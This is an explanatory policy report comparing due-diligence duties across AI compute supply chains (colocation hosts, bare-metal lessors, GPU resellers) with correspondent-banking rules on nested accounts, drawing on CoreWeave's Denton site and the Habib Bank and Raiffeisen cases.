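# Dividing due-diligence duties among colocation hosts, bare-metal lessors and GPU resellers

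## The companies between a data-centre building and an AI training run

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running together for weeks or months. Few developers own all the machines they use and the buildings that house them, so most rent computing power, often through several companies. One company owns the building, another owns the chips, and others rent out or resell access.

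Due diligence means the checks a company makes on a customer before and during a contract, and the records it keeps of them. Its core is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks developed to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. A government that wants to know who is training a large model has to decide which companies in the chain must make these checks, and on whom.

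Firms that rent out chips are a natural checkpoint for AI oversight. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the computation behind leading models had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, beyond what most developers could run in their own data centres. The rental firms bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), which converts into a total number of operations, so they already know roughly how large a model each customer could train. They can also cut a customer off at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip or control its use. Egan and Heim were partly concerned with export controls, since US rules at the time restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not remote use of the same chips, a gap that US rules of 2026 address.

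In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues widened the idea into four jobs for a computing company: securing the models on its machines, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by limiting access. To enforce rules, a provider might refuse large-scale access to a developer who lacks official permission to train. No international AI licence of that kind exists as of December 2026, though a provider can still ask a customer for its name, owners and plans.

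Some of the industry doubts that identity checks achieve much. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting and cloud companies, cited a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce malicious use of US infrastructure. That conclusion concerned cyberattacks, which require only a few cheap servers and a plausible false name. It applies less to large training runs, because a customer who wants tens of thousands of chips for three months has to negotiate an expensive contract, and each provider has only a handful of such customers to check.

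### The layers

A colocation host supplies space, power, cooling and network connections for machines that its tenants own or control. It is the company furthest upstream in the chain, where upstream means towards the building and the chips. The end user, the organisation or person that decides what the chips compute, is furthest downstream.

The next company owns the chips. It often operates them too, but a leasing company can hold title to racks of servers it never touches, and it may know only the operator that pays the lease.

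Companies rent out the machines in two main ways. A bare-metal lessor rents out whole physical servers, and the customer controls the operating system and all the software that runs on it. A seller of GPU-as-a-service rents out access to chips, usually by the hour or under a term contract, and manages some of the software itself, such as the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. Either kind of company can be called a "neocloud", which means a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Hyperscalers, by contrast, are the large general-purpose clouds such as Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's.

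A reseller buys capacity from another provider and sells some or all of it to a third party. Online marketplaces similarly match people who have idle chips with people who want them, although some marketplaces never become a party to the rental contract. Capacity can pass through several resellers, and each one adds a contract between the end user and the company that runs the machines.

One company can fill several of these roles. CoreWeave, a neocloud based in New Jersey, rents space from colocation hosts, buys chips, rents out bare-metal servers and sells managed software that runs on them. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, it has also begun to develop its own data centres, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Its main competitors are the hyperscalers, several of which are also its customers.

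A developer that trains on its own chips in its own building fills every role, so no outside company is left to check it. Heim and colleagues saw a similar weakness where the developer and provider are close partners, because both gain from fast progress, which gives them an incentive to collude on false reports. They proposed outside scrutiny for such cases, with protection for whistleblowers and perhaps direct inspection.

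### A chain in Texas

A data-centre site in Denton, north of Dallas, shows how the roles fit together and how hard it is for outsiders to confirm the last one. The host, Core Scientific, used to mine bitcoin there and is converting the site for AI. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, the company described itself as a provider of high-density colocation and reported about 350 megawatts (MW) of power switched on for CoreWeave across its sites, with about 590 MW due by early 2027.

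The chips at Denton belong to CoreWeave. *CoreWeave Denton TX*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centres, draws on satellite images and company disclosures. It puts the site at 262 MW of power for computing equipment by July 2026. That power supplies chips estimated at 253,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning they have the same computing speed as that many Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022. The entry puts the cost at $9.9 billion.

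The user is probably OpenAI. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that CoreWeave planned to lease the finished capacity to OpenAI. A month later, The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) cited a report by The Information, which had seen internal company messages, that more than 16,000 GPUs were running at the Texas site.

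Company filings support CoreWeave's contracts with the companies on either side of it, but don't tie those contracts to particular buildings. CoreWeave reports a master services agreement with OpenAI from May 2025 and a September 2025 order under it worth up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave expands OpenAI pact with new US$6.5 billion contract* (2025) put the total value of the two companies' agreements at $22.4 billion. The evidence linking OpenAI to the halls in Denton is press reporting, so Epoch AI lists the user as "OpenAI (likely)". An outsider can identify the building, its power supply and the owner of the chips at one of the better-documented AI sites in the world, but has to infer who uses it. A regulator without the right to see the contracts would be in much the same position.

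This chain used to include one more company. In 2023 Verdict reported, citing an unnamed source, that Microsoft had signed with CoreWeave to ensure OpenAI, which then ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, would have enough computing capacity. Under that agreement, Microsoft was CoreWeave's customer and OpenAI was Microsoft's. Microsoft still supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, but that figure does not show how much of the capacity served OpenAI and how much served Microsoft's own products.

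Around the time of CoreWeave's stock-market listing in March 2025, Microsoft turned down an option on a further $12 billion of capacity and OpenAI took it, according to a Semafor report summarised in Keegan's *Microsoft passes on $12 billion worth of CoreWeave data center capacity*. This shortened the chain, because CoreWeave would now sign directly with the likely end user for that capacity. The chips did not have to change. Which company has the end user's name on record depends on how the parties arrange their contracts, and they can rearrange them quickly.

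### What each company can see and stop

Heim and colleagues compiled the most detailed list of what a provider can observe, but they had in mind a company that both owns and operates its data centre. When different companies own and operate it, each has only part of that information. The table divides the information according to which company holds each contract, meter and switch.

| Layer | Identities it holds | Power draw | Network traffic | Chip-hours | Workload | What it can stop |
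|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation host | Its tenant, who usually owns or leases the machines | Yes, by hall or by rack | Volume at most, and only where it supplies the connection | No, but it can estimate chips from power | No | Power, cooling and physical access, usually for a whole tenant |
| Chip owner that leaves operation to others | The operator that leases the machines | No | No | Only if the lease requires reports | No | The lease, slowly |
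| Bare-metal lessor | Its customer, its host and the owner of the chips | Yes, by server | Yes, volume and pattern, inside and outside the cluster | Yes | Not directly; it can infer the type | Servers, network connection, account |
| GPU-as-a-service seller | Its customer, its host and the owner of the chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with the activity of each chip | Type and scale; code and data only with permission or under legal compulsion | Account, servers, often single jobs |
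| Reseller or marketplace | Its buyer, and the provider it buys from | No | Usually no | Yes, for what it sells | No, unless it runs software of its own on the machines | The buyer's account |
| End user | Itself and its direct supplier | Only if the supplier reports it | Its own | Yes | Yes | Its own run |

A host can shut down the computing in its building. CoreWeave warns its investors that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities", and lists among its risks that the owners could end its contracts, limit its bandwidth or shut a site down. But if a neocloud fills a hall with the jobs of two hundred customers and one of them breaks a rule, a host that cuts the power stops all two hundred. The neocloud, as the lessor, can close that customer's account without affecting the others.

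The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that when a reseller handles the sale, the company that owns the infrastructure may have no reason to hold the buyer's contact or payment details. Resellers guard those details because a supplier who knew their customers could approach them directly. The coalition had a stake in the argument, as it was opposing a US rule that would have put the same identification duties on every company in the chain. Its description of the trade is still plausible, and it implies that the company with the best view of the machines may not know the end user's name, which may be held by a company with no view of them.

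These kinds of information also differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. Heim and colleagues rated the billing data (which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours) as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A customer can distort the power and traffic figures, but only by running its machines less efficiently. Names, addresses and payment details are the easiest to fake. Because a KYC check is meant to establish identity, a reliable measure of scale can help show which customers warrant checks beyond their paperwork.

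### Why bare metal hides the workload

On a conventional cloud server, the provider runs a layer of software called a hypervisor beneath the customer's operating system. The hypervisor divides the physical machine into virtual ones and keeps customers apart. It also lets the provider's staff measure, from inside the machine, how hard the processors are working and how much data is moving.

A bare-metal server has no such layer. The customer holds root access, the administrator's right to install, change or delete any software on the machine, and could remove any monitoring program the lessor had left there. The customer can also encrypt the disks. Counters inside each AI chip record how many instructions it has executed, but reading them normally takes privileged software on the server, which the customer controls.

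The lessor can still monitor and control some things outside the operating system. It knows which servers it assigned to whom and for how long, it can measure the power each one draws, and, as Heim and colleagues note, it keeps control of the network even when the customer runs all the software. Network traffic is useful evidence because chips training a single model must exchange results constantly. Heavy, regular traffic among thousands of servers therefore suggests that they are working on one job, whatever that job is.

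The label "bare metal" is also a limited guide for regulators, because what a lessor can see depends on the software in each contract as well as on the kind of server. CoreWeave rents out servers without a hypervisor because the extra layer reduces performance, but it still keeps customers separate by using dedicated processors that handle networking and security apart from the main chips. It also sells a monitoring system, Mission Control, that gives customers a live picture of their GPUs, network and storage. One of its features finds "stragglers", chips that lag behind the others, which requires data on how each chip is performing. A lessor regains much of the view it gave up with the hypervisor when it runs such tools for a customer, but not when the customer declines them.

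### Whether a provider can tell what its customers run

In its comments to the US Department of Commerce, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers of rented infrastructure "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". It argued that they could not know when a customer was training an AI model and would have to rely on the customer to report it. Even a provider that could look at the software would probably lack staff able to judge whether a model met a technical definition.

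Heim and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in the same year, though much of the disagreement is over what "monitor" means. They agreed that a provider cannot examine a customer's code, training data or model without direct access, which providers rule out except with permission, for maintenance or under legal compulsion. But they thought that, for large jobs, providers could determine what type of work a customer is doing and how much computation it uses from data that they mostly hold already. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers of various sizes said they often collected data on cluster and server activity to improve their services.

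The simplest way to recognise a likely training run is from the customer's order alone. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for months is far more likely to be training a large model than one who rents fifty. Usage patterns allow a finer test. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that they expected large-scale training to involve tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular patterns of communication between servers, and little traffic with the outside internet during the run. A deployed model should look different because users' requests keep arriving from outside.

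The evidence for such classifiers is encouraging but thin. Heim and colleagues cite one project that used records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips at an MIT computing centre. Classifiers trained on these records told ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy, and other researchers came close using only data on power draw. But most of the jobs came from researchers who ran them for the purpose, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use, and none came from a customer trying to avoid detection. A 5% error rate would also be a serious problem, because each false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to a government.

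The signature is also changing. CoreWeave now advertises single clusters on which a customer can run training, inference (the everyday use of a finished model) and reinforcement learning side by side. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the scores they receive, so the work alternates between something like inference and something like training. A classifier built on the steady pattern of 2024 could misclassify it. Heim and colleagues expected such changes and recommended regular updates. They also recommended that customers declare their purpose, so that the provider can compare the declaration with the measurements.

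A customer who wants to hide a training run can disguise it or divide it among several providers. Unusual number formats, dummy traffic or deliberately idle chips can disguise a run, but they waste money when the run costs tens of millions of dollars. If the customer divides the run, each provider sees only a harmless fraction. A provider can fairly easily add up a customer's use across its own data centres, but competitors would have to share information about their clients to calculate the total. Heim and colleagues argued that a threshold just above the largest existing models makes division impractical, because the next generation usually needs about ten times more computation and would have to be spread over more than ten providers. That argument counts only the companies that own large clusters. A buyer who rents from ten resellers might be using the machines of just two neoclouds,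 each of which would see five apparently unrelated customers.

The coalition is right that a provider cannot tell whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. Its members are mostly small and medium-sized firms, including web hosts and domain registrars, and have little reason to build classifiers. But its statement is too broad for a company that rents out ten thousand linked chips. To bill its customers, such a company must know how many chips it rented, to whom and for how long.

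### Estimating chips from the power meter

The colocation host has no order book for chips, but it does have the electricity meter. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. With its share of the server's other processors, the memory, the network equipment and the cooling, about 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable allowance. If a tenant draws 10 MW:

10,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 7,100 chips

So the host can say that its tenant runs about 7,000 H100s, without having seen a single program or packet of data.

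The host can convert that into a quantity of training using what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, which multiplies the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the customer achieves, and the duration. They estimate that a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order of 2023, takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the chips achieve 34% of their peak speed. That is 5.4 million chip-days, so 7,000 chips would need a little over two years at the same rate.

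Their figure looks conservative. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 34% of that is about 2.9 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would then take about 3.4 million chip-days, or 38,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,000 chips for about 16 months. On either figure, a 10 MW tenant would take a long time to reach the threshold. A tenant who finished such a run in 90 days would draw between 53 and 84 MW throughout, which no host could overlook. The whole Denton site could complete the run in two to three weeks.

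One weakness of the estimate is that it depends on the generation of the chips. At Denton, Epoch AI's figures work out to about 1.04 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, because the newer Nvidia B200 chips there do more work per watt. At that rate, the same 10 MW would run the equivalent of about 9,700 H100s, a third more than the first estimate, on fewer physical chips. A host can correct for this if it knows which model its tenant installed, and it probably does, because it has to design the cooling around the chips.

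Contracted power is a worse guide than metered power to the number of chips installed. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted 67 MW of billable capacity at Denton, from which it inferred 65,000 H100-equivalents. Since each B200 counts for a little over two H100s, that would be more than 25,000 chips. Two weeks later, The Energy Mag relayed a count of "more than 16,000". The two figures may not be counting quite the same thing, but one would expect a gap in this direction at a new site, where a host starts to bill for a hall before the tenant has filled it.

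The host also cannot tell from power use alone what the machines are for. Denton was a bitcoin mine for years, and its meter would have shown a large, steady load then too. The host cannot break down its tenant's total power use by customer either. Seven thousand chips might be working on one model for one developer, or on small jobs for several hundred customers of a neocloud, some of them resellers with customers of their own. Telling these cases apart requires matching servers to accounts, and the lessor is the company that can do that.

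## How banks check customers that serve other banks

Banks have long served other banks whose customers they never meet, and a lessor that sells to a reseller is in the same position. Regulators have written detailed rules for this business, and enforcement cases and payment statistics give some idea of how the rules have worked.

### One payment through three banks

Suppose a shop in Samoa owes $40,000 to a supplier in Ohio. The shop's bank has no account in the United States. It does have a dollar account at a larger bank in Fiji, and the Fijian bank has a dollar account at a bank in New York, where the supplier also happens to bank. The payment takes three steps:

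1. The Samoan bank takes $40,000 from the shop's account and sends a payment message to the Fijian bank.
2. The Fijian bank takes $40,000 from the Samoan bank's account and sends a message to the New York bank.
3. The New York bank takes $40,000 from the Fijian bank's account and adds it to the supplier's.

When a payment crosses the Pacific, each bank changes the balances on its own books and no cash moves. The banks send each other instructions, usually over the SWIFT messaging network.

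A correspondent bank holds an account through which another bank, the respondent, makes payments. The New York bank is the correspondent of the Fijian bank, which is the correspondent of the Samoan bank. The Samoan bank has a nested account, also called a downstream account, because it reaches New York through the Fijian bank's account.

Nesting is often legitimate. It can give smaller institutions access to the international financial system when they have no direct relationship with a large bank, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual that US bank examiners use. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.) Nesting also happens within countries, for example when a regional savings bank makes payments for local ones.

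The New York bank has a file on the Fijian bank that covers its owners, licence, business and expected payments, but it has no such file on the Samoan bank. The payment message ought to name the shop and may name the Samoan bank, but the New York bank has no records of its own to check either name against. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022), guidance from an association of large global banks, acknowledge that a correspondent "will not be in a position to verify identity" for the people behind the payments it handles. If the Fijian bank leaves out the names, or combines a day's payments into one transfer, the New York bank sees only that the Fijian bank spent some money. The New York bank could therefore move dollars for a bank it would have refused as a customer.

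### What the international standard requires

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its recommendations have no legal force of their own, so each country has to write them into its law. Recommendation 13 deals with correspondent banking across borders. In the text published by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, a correspondent must carry out its normal customer checks on the respondent and then do four more things:

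- It must gather enough information to understand the respondent's business fully, and judge from public sources its reputation and how well its home authorities supervise it. That includes finding out whether anyone has investigated it for money laundering or terrorist financing.
- It must assess the respondent's own controls against those crimes.
- It must get approval from senior management before starting a new relationship.
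- It must clearly understand which of the two institutions is responsible for what.

In the example, the New York bank would examine how the Fijian bank checks its customers, instead of checking those customers itself. Requiring senior approval takes the final decision away from the staff who sell accounts. Settling each bank's responsibilities matters when something goes wrong, such as when a payment arrives without the sender's name and one of the banks has to find out who sent it.

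Recommendation 13 also prohibits dealings with shell banks. A shell bank has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and does not belong to an effectively supervised financial group. A local agent or a few junior staff do not count as a presence, because the bank's real management has to be there. A correspondent must refuse shell banks as customers and satisfy itself that its respondents do not let shell banks use their accounts. The New York bank therefore needs some assurance about the banks that the Fijian bank serves, but only enough to rule out shell banks.

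For years it was unclear how much further a correspondent had to look. Compliance staff spoke of "know your customer's customer", and some banks concluded they had to check everyone who might send money through a respondent. A correspondent with 200 respondents, each with 100,000 customers, would then have to check 20 million people whom the respondents should already have checked. Many banks found it easier to stop serving entire regions or types of customer.

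FATF responded with guidance in October 2016. According to a summary by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, the recommendations do not require a correspondent to carry out due diligence on each of its respondents' customers. FATF added that correspondent relationships vary in risk and that any extra checks should be in proportion to that risk. It also said that dropping whole classes of customer, known as "de-risking", goes against its recommendations, because people who lose access to banks may turn to channels that are harder to monitor.

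A correspondent still has to watch the payments, and it can ask the respondent about any that look odd. The Wolfsberg principles tell banks to expect full and timely answers, and to treat a failure to answer as evidence when they next review the relationship. The correspondent therefore learns about an individual customer of the respondent when a payment gives it a reason to ask.

### Payable-through accounts and borrowed checks

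FATF applies a stricter rule to payable-through accounts, which a respondent's customers can use directly. If the Fijian bank's account in New York were payable-through, the Samoan shop could write a cheque on it or send instructions straight to the New York bank. The Fijian bank might then not see a payment before it went through.

For these accounts, the correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has checked every customer who has direct access and can hand over the results on request. Even here, the New York bank does not have to repeat the checks.

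Recommendation 17 covers another arrangement, in which a bank takes on its own customer but relies on another firm's checks. If the Samoan shop opened an account in New York, the New York bank might rely on the Fijian bank to identify the shop's owner. Countries may allow this, but the bank that relies on the checks remains responsible for them, even if the other firm made the error. It has to obtain the identifying information immediately, be able to get copies of the documents without delay, and satisfy itself that the other firm is properly supervised.

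The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, takes a similar approach to referred customers. Under its *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), a bank should not rely on an introducer whose standards are weaker than the bank's own, so it has to monitor the rules in the introducer's country. A bank that relies on checks made elsewhere in its own group should still obtain the customer's information, because it may need to report that customer to the authorities.

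Under Recommendation 13, the shop never becomes the New York bank's customer, and the New York bank is responsible for how well it judged the Fijian bank. When Recommendation 17 applies instead, the New York bank takes on the shop as a customer and is responsible for it.

### The US rule

In the United States, 31 CFR 1010.610 governs foreign correspondent accounts and implements section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The rule covers regular dealings but not one-off transactions. It treats the US branch of a foreign bank as a US bank, so the branch must apply the rule even to accounts it holds for its own foreign affiliates.

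A bank must do basic due diligence on every foreign correspondent account. It has to assess the risk from the respondent's business, markets and record on money laundering, the purpose of the account, the history of the relationship and the supervision in the respondent's home country. It then periodically checks whether the account's activity matches what it was told to expect. The FFIEC notes that this review does not ordinarily involve scrutinizing every transaction.

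Enhanced diligence becomes compulsory when a respondent operates under any of these licences:

- an offshore licence, which bars the holder from doing business with the citizens of the issuing country or in its currency;
- a licence from a country that an international body has designated as uncooperative on money laundering, if the United States belongs to that body and agrees with the designation;
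- a licence from a country that the US Treasury has designated for special measures because of money laundering.

The US bank must then take reasonable steps to scrutinise the account more closely. Where appropriate, this includes studying the respondent's anti-money-laundering programme and monitoring payments through the account. For a payable-through account, it also includes finding out who has authority to direct transactions, where the money comes from and who beneficially owns it. FATF would let the respondent keep such information until someone asks for it, but the US rule can require the correspondent to collect it.

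The bank must also determine whether the respondent holds correspondent accounts for other foreign banks that use the respondent's US account. If so, the bank must obtain information relevant to assessing and reducing the risk, including, "as appropriate", the identity of these nested banks. The rule therefore does not require a full list of them in every case.

If the respondent's shares are not publicly traded, the bank has to identify each owner and the size of their stake. An owner here is anyone who directly or indirectly owns, controls or can vote at least 10% of any class of the respondent's securities. Members of one family, including first cousins and in-laws, count as one person. Two sisters with 6% each therefore count as one owner with 12%, and the bank has to identify them both.

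A bank's procedures must also set out when, if it cannot complete these checks, it should refuse to open an account, suspend transactions, file a suspicious activity report with the authorities or close the account. The rule leaves the choice among these steps to the bank. The Basel Committee is stricter. It says a bank that cannot complete its checks should not open the account, and should close or block an existing account if problems with it cannot be resolved. The committee allows a bank to finish verifying a customer after business has begun only where waiting would disrupt normal business, and then under restrictions.

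The main weakness of the US rule for nested accounts is its trigger. The duty to ask about nesting depends on the respondent's licence, not on the number or quality of the banks behind it. If the Fijian bank has an ordinary licence from a country on neither list, the New York bank has no express duty to ask whether other banks use the account. The FFIEC manual says that nesting may also be relevant to the basic risk assessment and that a bank may choose to ask, but it also states that US regulations contain "no general requirement" to carry out diligence on a respondent's customers. This keeps costs down for the great majority of accounts, but a risky bank can use the account through a respectable one, and a less careful bank can comply with the rule without asking questions that a careful bank might ask.

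### Finding a nested bank from its payments

A respondent may not volunteer that it serves other banks, so examiners also look for nesting in the account activity. FFIEC's manual, which draws on the Basel Committee's guidelines for its description of nesting, gives two signs of it. The respondent may send or receive payments involving countries where it has no known business, or the volume or frequency of payments may be well above what it would normally generate. If the Fijian bank had said it served local sugar exporters and then began to send hundreds of payments a day for shops in Samoa, the New York bank would have grounds to ask why.

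Neither sign is proof, because a respondent may have opened a new line of business or a large customer may have expanded abroad. The test also works only if the correspondent wrote down what activity it expected when it opened the account. A vague description such as "general trade payments" would fit almost anything.

The risk of a nested account depends on who is using it. FFIEC lists the nested institutions' size, location, services and customers as risk factors, along with how transparent their payment messages are. The Wolfsberg Group asks correspondent banks to look at similar facts and at how closely the respondent examines the nested institutions' controls. It also asks them to establish whether the respondent has controls to keep names and other details in the payment messages.

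Much of this information comes from the respondent. The Wolfsberg Group publishes a standard questionnaire on a bank's controls so that each correspondent doesn't have to write its own, but it warns that a completed form does not fulfil the correspondent's duty. Its principles recommend visiting the respondent's premises unless other measures suffice, and periodically comparing the controls the respondent described with how they work in practice. The group also says banks should avoid any relationship with shell banks, unlicensed or unregulated institutions, and respondents that raise serious concerns or have inadequate controls they will not fix.

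A correspondent can put some of these duties in a contract, for example by limiting third-party access to the account or obliging the respondent to answer information requests. US rules allow this but do not require it.

### Habib Bank and its New York branch

Habib Bank, the largest bank in Pakistan, opened a branch in New York in 1978, mainly to clear dollar payments. In 2015 the branch processed about $287 billion in correspondent transactions. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) had found weaknesses in the branch's controls almost every year since 2006, and in August 2017 it brought charges and sought a penalty of nearly $630 million.

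The nested accounts in the case involved Al Rajhi, a large private Saudi bank that accounted for almost a quarter of the New York branch's transactions. According to a summary of the charges in Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Pursues $630 Million Fine Against Bank* (2017), Al Rajhi held an account at Habib's head office and used it to clear payments for several of its affiliates, including branches in Malaysia and Jordan. A payment from the Malaysian branch could pass through Al Rajhi's account at the head office before it reached New York.

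The law firm reported that this activity was "entirely unknown to New York Branch management". Neither the customer file nor the correspondence mentioned it, and the branch's monitoring system did not detect it. The branch had relied on screening at head office, which DFS considered at least as weak as the branch's own. The nested users belonged to the respondent bank's own customer, and the chain began inside Habib's group, where one might expect information to be shared most easily.

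Habib settled on 7 September 2017. It agreed to pay $225 million and give up its New York licence, and an outside consultant had to review more of its past transactions. The settlement also covered many failures that DFS alleged beyond the nested accounts. Some 13,000 payment messages lacked essential information, such as the sender or recipient. The branch also kept a "good guy" list of supposedly safe customers, which let more than $250 million pass without screening, although some names on it matched entries on the US sanctions list. Staff had closed 855 alerts in batches without proper review. Nesting was a substantial part of the case, but the repeated failure to fix known problems probably mattered more to the outcome.

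The settlement also made the limit that FATF had set eleven months earlier less clear. DFS faulted Habib for handling billions of dollars for Al Rajhi without information about Al Rajhi's customers. Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to Pay $225M Fine and Close Its New York Branch* (2017) warned that this would add to the uncertainty over whether banks had to know their customers' customers. One can reconcile DFS's position with FATF's, since DFS also complained that Habib had not properly compared Al Rajhi's expected activity with its actual activity, which is an ordinary duty towards a direct customer. But after a $225 million penalty, a compliance officer might understandably check more than FATF required, or close the account.

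### Other ways to police the hidden link

A smaller Austrian case concerns nesting more directly. Austria's Financial Market Authority, FMA (2024), fined Raiffeisen Bank International €2.07 million because the bank could not prove that two foreign respondents made adequate checks against money laundering. According to Raiffeisen Bank International's *FMA administrative proceeding*, the dispute concerned how those respondents checked the customers of their own correspondent business, who were the nested users of the accounts.

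The regulator faulted Raiffeisen for failing to satisfy itself about the respondents' procedures, but did not require it to check the nested customers itself. This is close to how Recommendation 13 is meant to work. The regulator did not allege that any money laundering had taken place. The fine came in June 2024, more than five years after the inspection in early 2019. Raiffeisen calls the allegations unfounded and appealed in July 2024. The FMA's notice records the appeal but no ruling on it, so the case remains weak evidence of what a court would require.

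US law allows a more direct approach when the government has already identified a bank as dangerous. In February 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, proposed to cut off MBaer, a Swiss merchant bank, under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. US financial institutions would have to close any correspondent account for MBaer. They would also have to take reasonable steps to avoid processing its transactions through the accounts of other foreign banks, because MBaer could otherwise use those banks to reach the US financial system.

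According to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting Off Swiss Bank MBaer’s U.S. Financial System Access* (2026), a correspondent would notify any respondent that it knows or believes to serve MBaer that the respondent may not give MBaer access to the account. It would also search the transaction records it keeps in the normal course of business for signs that MBaer was using the account indirectly. This takes far less work than identifying every nested bank, because each correspondent is looking for one name. But the government has to find the bank first, and a respondent could defeat the search by removing MBaer's name from its payment messages.

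### The retreat from risky relationships

A bank can avoid all these duties by closing the account. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) uses SWIFT data to show that the number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, even as payments grew in number and value. The number of country pairs with payments between them fell from about 10,800 to 9,800.

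Banks continued to withdraw from correspondent banking. In the last figures of its official series, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks, reported that the number of active correspondents fell between 2011 and 2022 by 19% for Northern America, 30% for Asia, 34% for Africa and 47% for the rest of the Americas (CPMI, 2023). Its counts for smaller regions add up to a worldwide fall of about a third, from roughly 187,000 to 125,000. These figures count connections, so a bank that deals with several countries appears several times.

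The steepest falls were in the Pacific, at 63% in Melanesia, which includes Fiji, and 54% in Polynesia, which includes Samoa. But Rice and colleagues found that, in general, a country's size made little difference to its rate of loss up to 2018. They also found that a complete loss of access was rare. They cite a World Bank study of eight emerging economies, which found limited effects on the wider economy because local banks managed with fewer correspondents, though sometimes at a higher price. Evidence from Asia and the Pacific was more worrying for small states that depend on money sent home by migrants.

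It is hard to say how far compliance costs caused the retreat. Rice and colleagues cite a 2017 FSB survey in which about 40% of banks gave a change in business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said they had ended relationships that had become unprofitable, because of the required due diligence or for other economic reasons. About 22% had ended relationships over compliance or reputation. The second answer combines the cost of due diligence with ordinary lack of profit, and the third combines fear of a fine with fear of bad publicity. The figures are also shares of banks, so they do not show how many relationships ended for each reason.

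Differences between countries give firmer evidence that money-laundering risk contributed to the loss of correspondents. Rice and colleagues found that countries which FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than other countries did. Corruption also went with larger losses, while economic growth and trade went with smaller ones. Bank mergers explained little. Rice and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and it cannot separate the cost of checks from the danger of dealing with a country where crime is common, so banks might have left such countries even if the checks had cost nothing.

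Some of the decline was also intended, because the rules are working when a correspondent drops a respondent that has no serious controls. They do harm when a correspondent drops a sound bank because the account earns less than the checks cost, which is most likely for a small bank in a poor country. FATF's guidance was supposed to prevent this by limiting what correspondents had to do, yet the number of correspondents kept falling in every region through 2022. The totals don't show whether it would have fallen faster without the guidance.

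The retreat may even have made nesting more common. Rice and colleagues found that most countries could still be reached through longer chains of banks. If a New York bank closes a Samoan bank's account, the Samoan bank can send the same payments through a bank in Fiji, and the New York bank will know less about them. Nobody can use the public data to measure how often this has happened, because CPMI can identify which pairs of countries exchange payment messages but not which messages belong to the same chain. CPMI's commitment to publish the data annually also ended with the 2022 figures.

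## Which banking rules fit rented compute

Commentators disagree about whether bank rules suit computing companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer checks on large computing providers "a natural extension of its success in finance". The law firm Freshfields described a US order on cloud identity checks as "anti-cloud laundering". Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said the government should not compare the two industries.

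These comparisons mostly concern general bank identity checks. The rules for correspondent accounts are a closer model for resale, because regulators wrote them for banks whose customers have customers of their own.

### Matching the roles

| In banking | In rented compute | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent bank | Bare-metal lessor or GPU-as-a-service seller that supplies a reseller | Good: it runs the machines and can cut off a user |
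| Respondent bank | Reseller that sells capacity under its own contracts | Good, except that it usually has no licence or supervisor |
| Respondent's customer | End user who buys from the reseller | Good |
| Nested bank | Second reseller that buys from the first | Good |
| Introducer who refers a customer | Marketplace that never becomes a party to the rental contract | Good: the user is the lessor's own customer |
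| None | Colocation host, or a leasing company that never operates the chips | Nearer to the bank's landlord or lender |

In banking terms, a reseller that serves an AI developer is an ordinary respondent with a customer. Nesting starts when the reseller supplies another reseller. Under the 2023 agreement described earlier, CoreWeave was the correspondent, Microsoft was the respondent and OpenAI was Microsoft's customer, so there was no nesting. There would have been nesting if Microsoft had sold the capacity to another cloud company that served OpenAI.

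A reseller may also keep some of the chips for its own work. FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) suggests that a money-transfer firm could hold one account for its own business and another for its customers' payments. A lessor could likewise ask a reseller to use separate accounts for its own work and its customers' work, and would then know which servers might have an unknown user.

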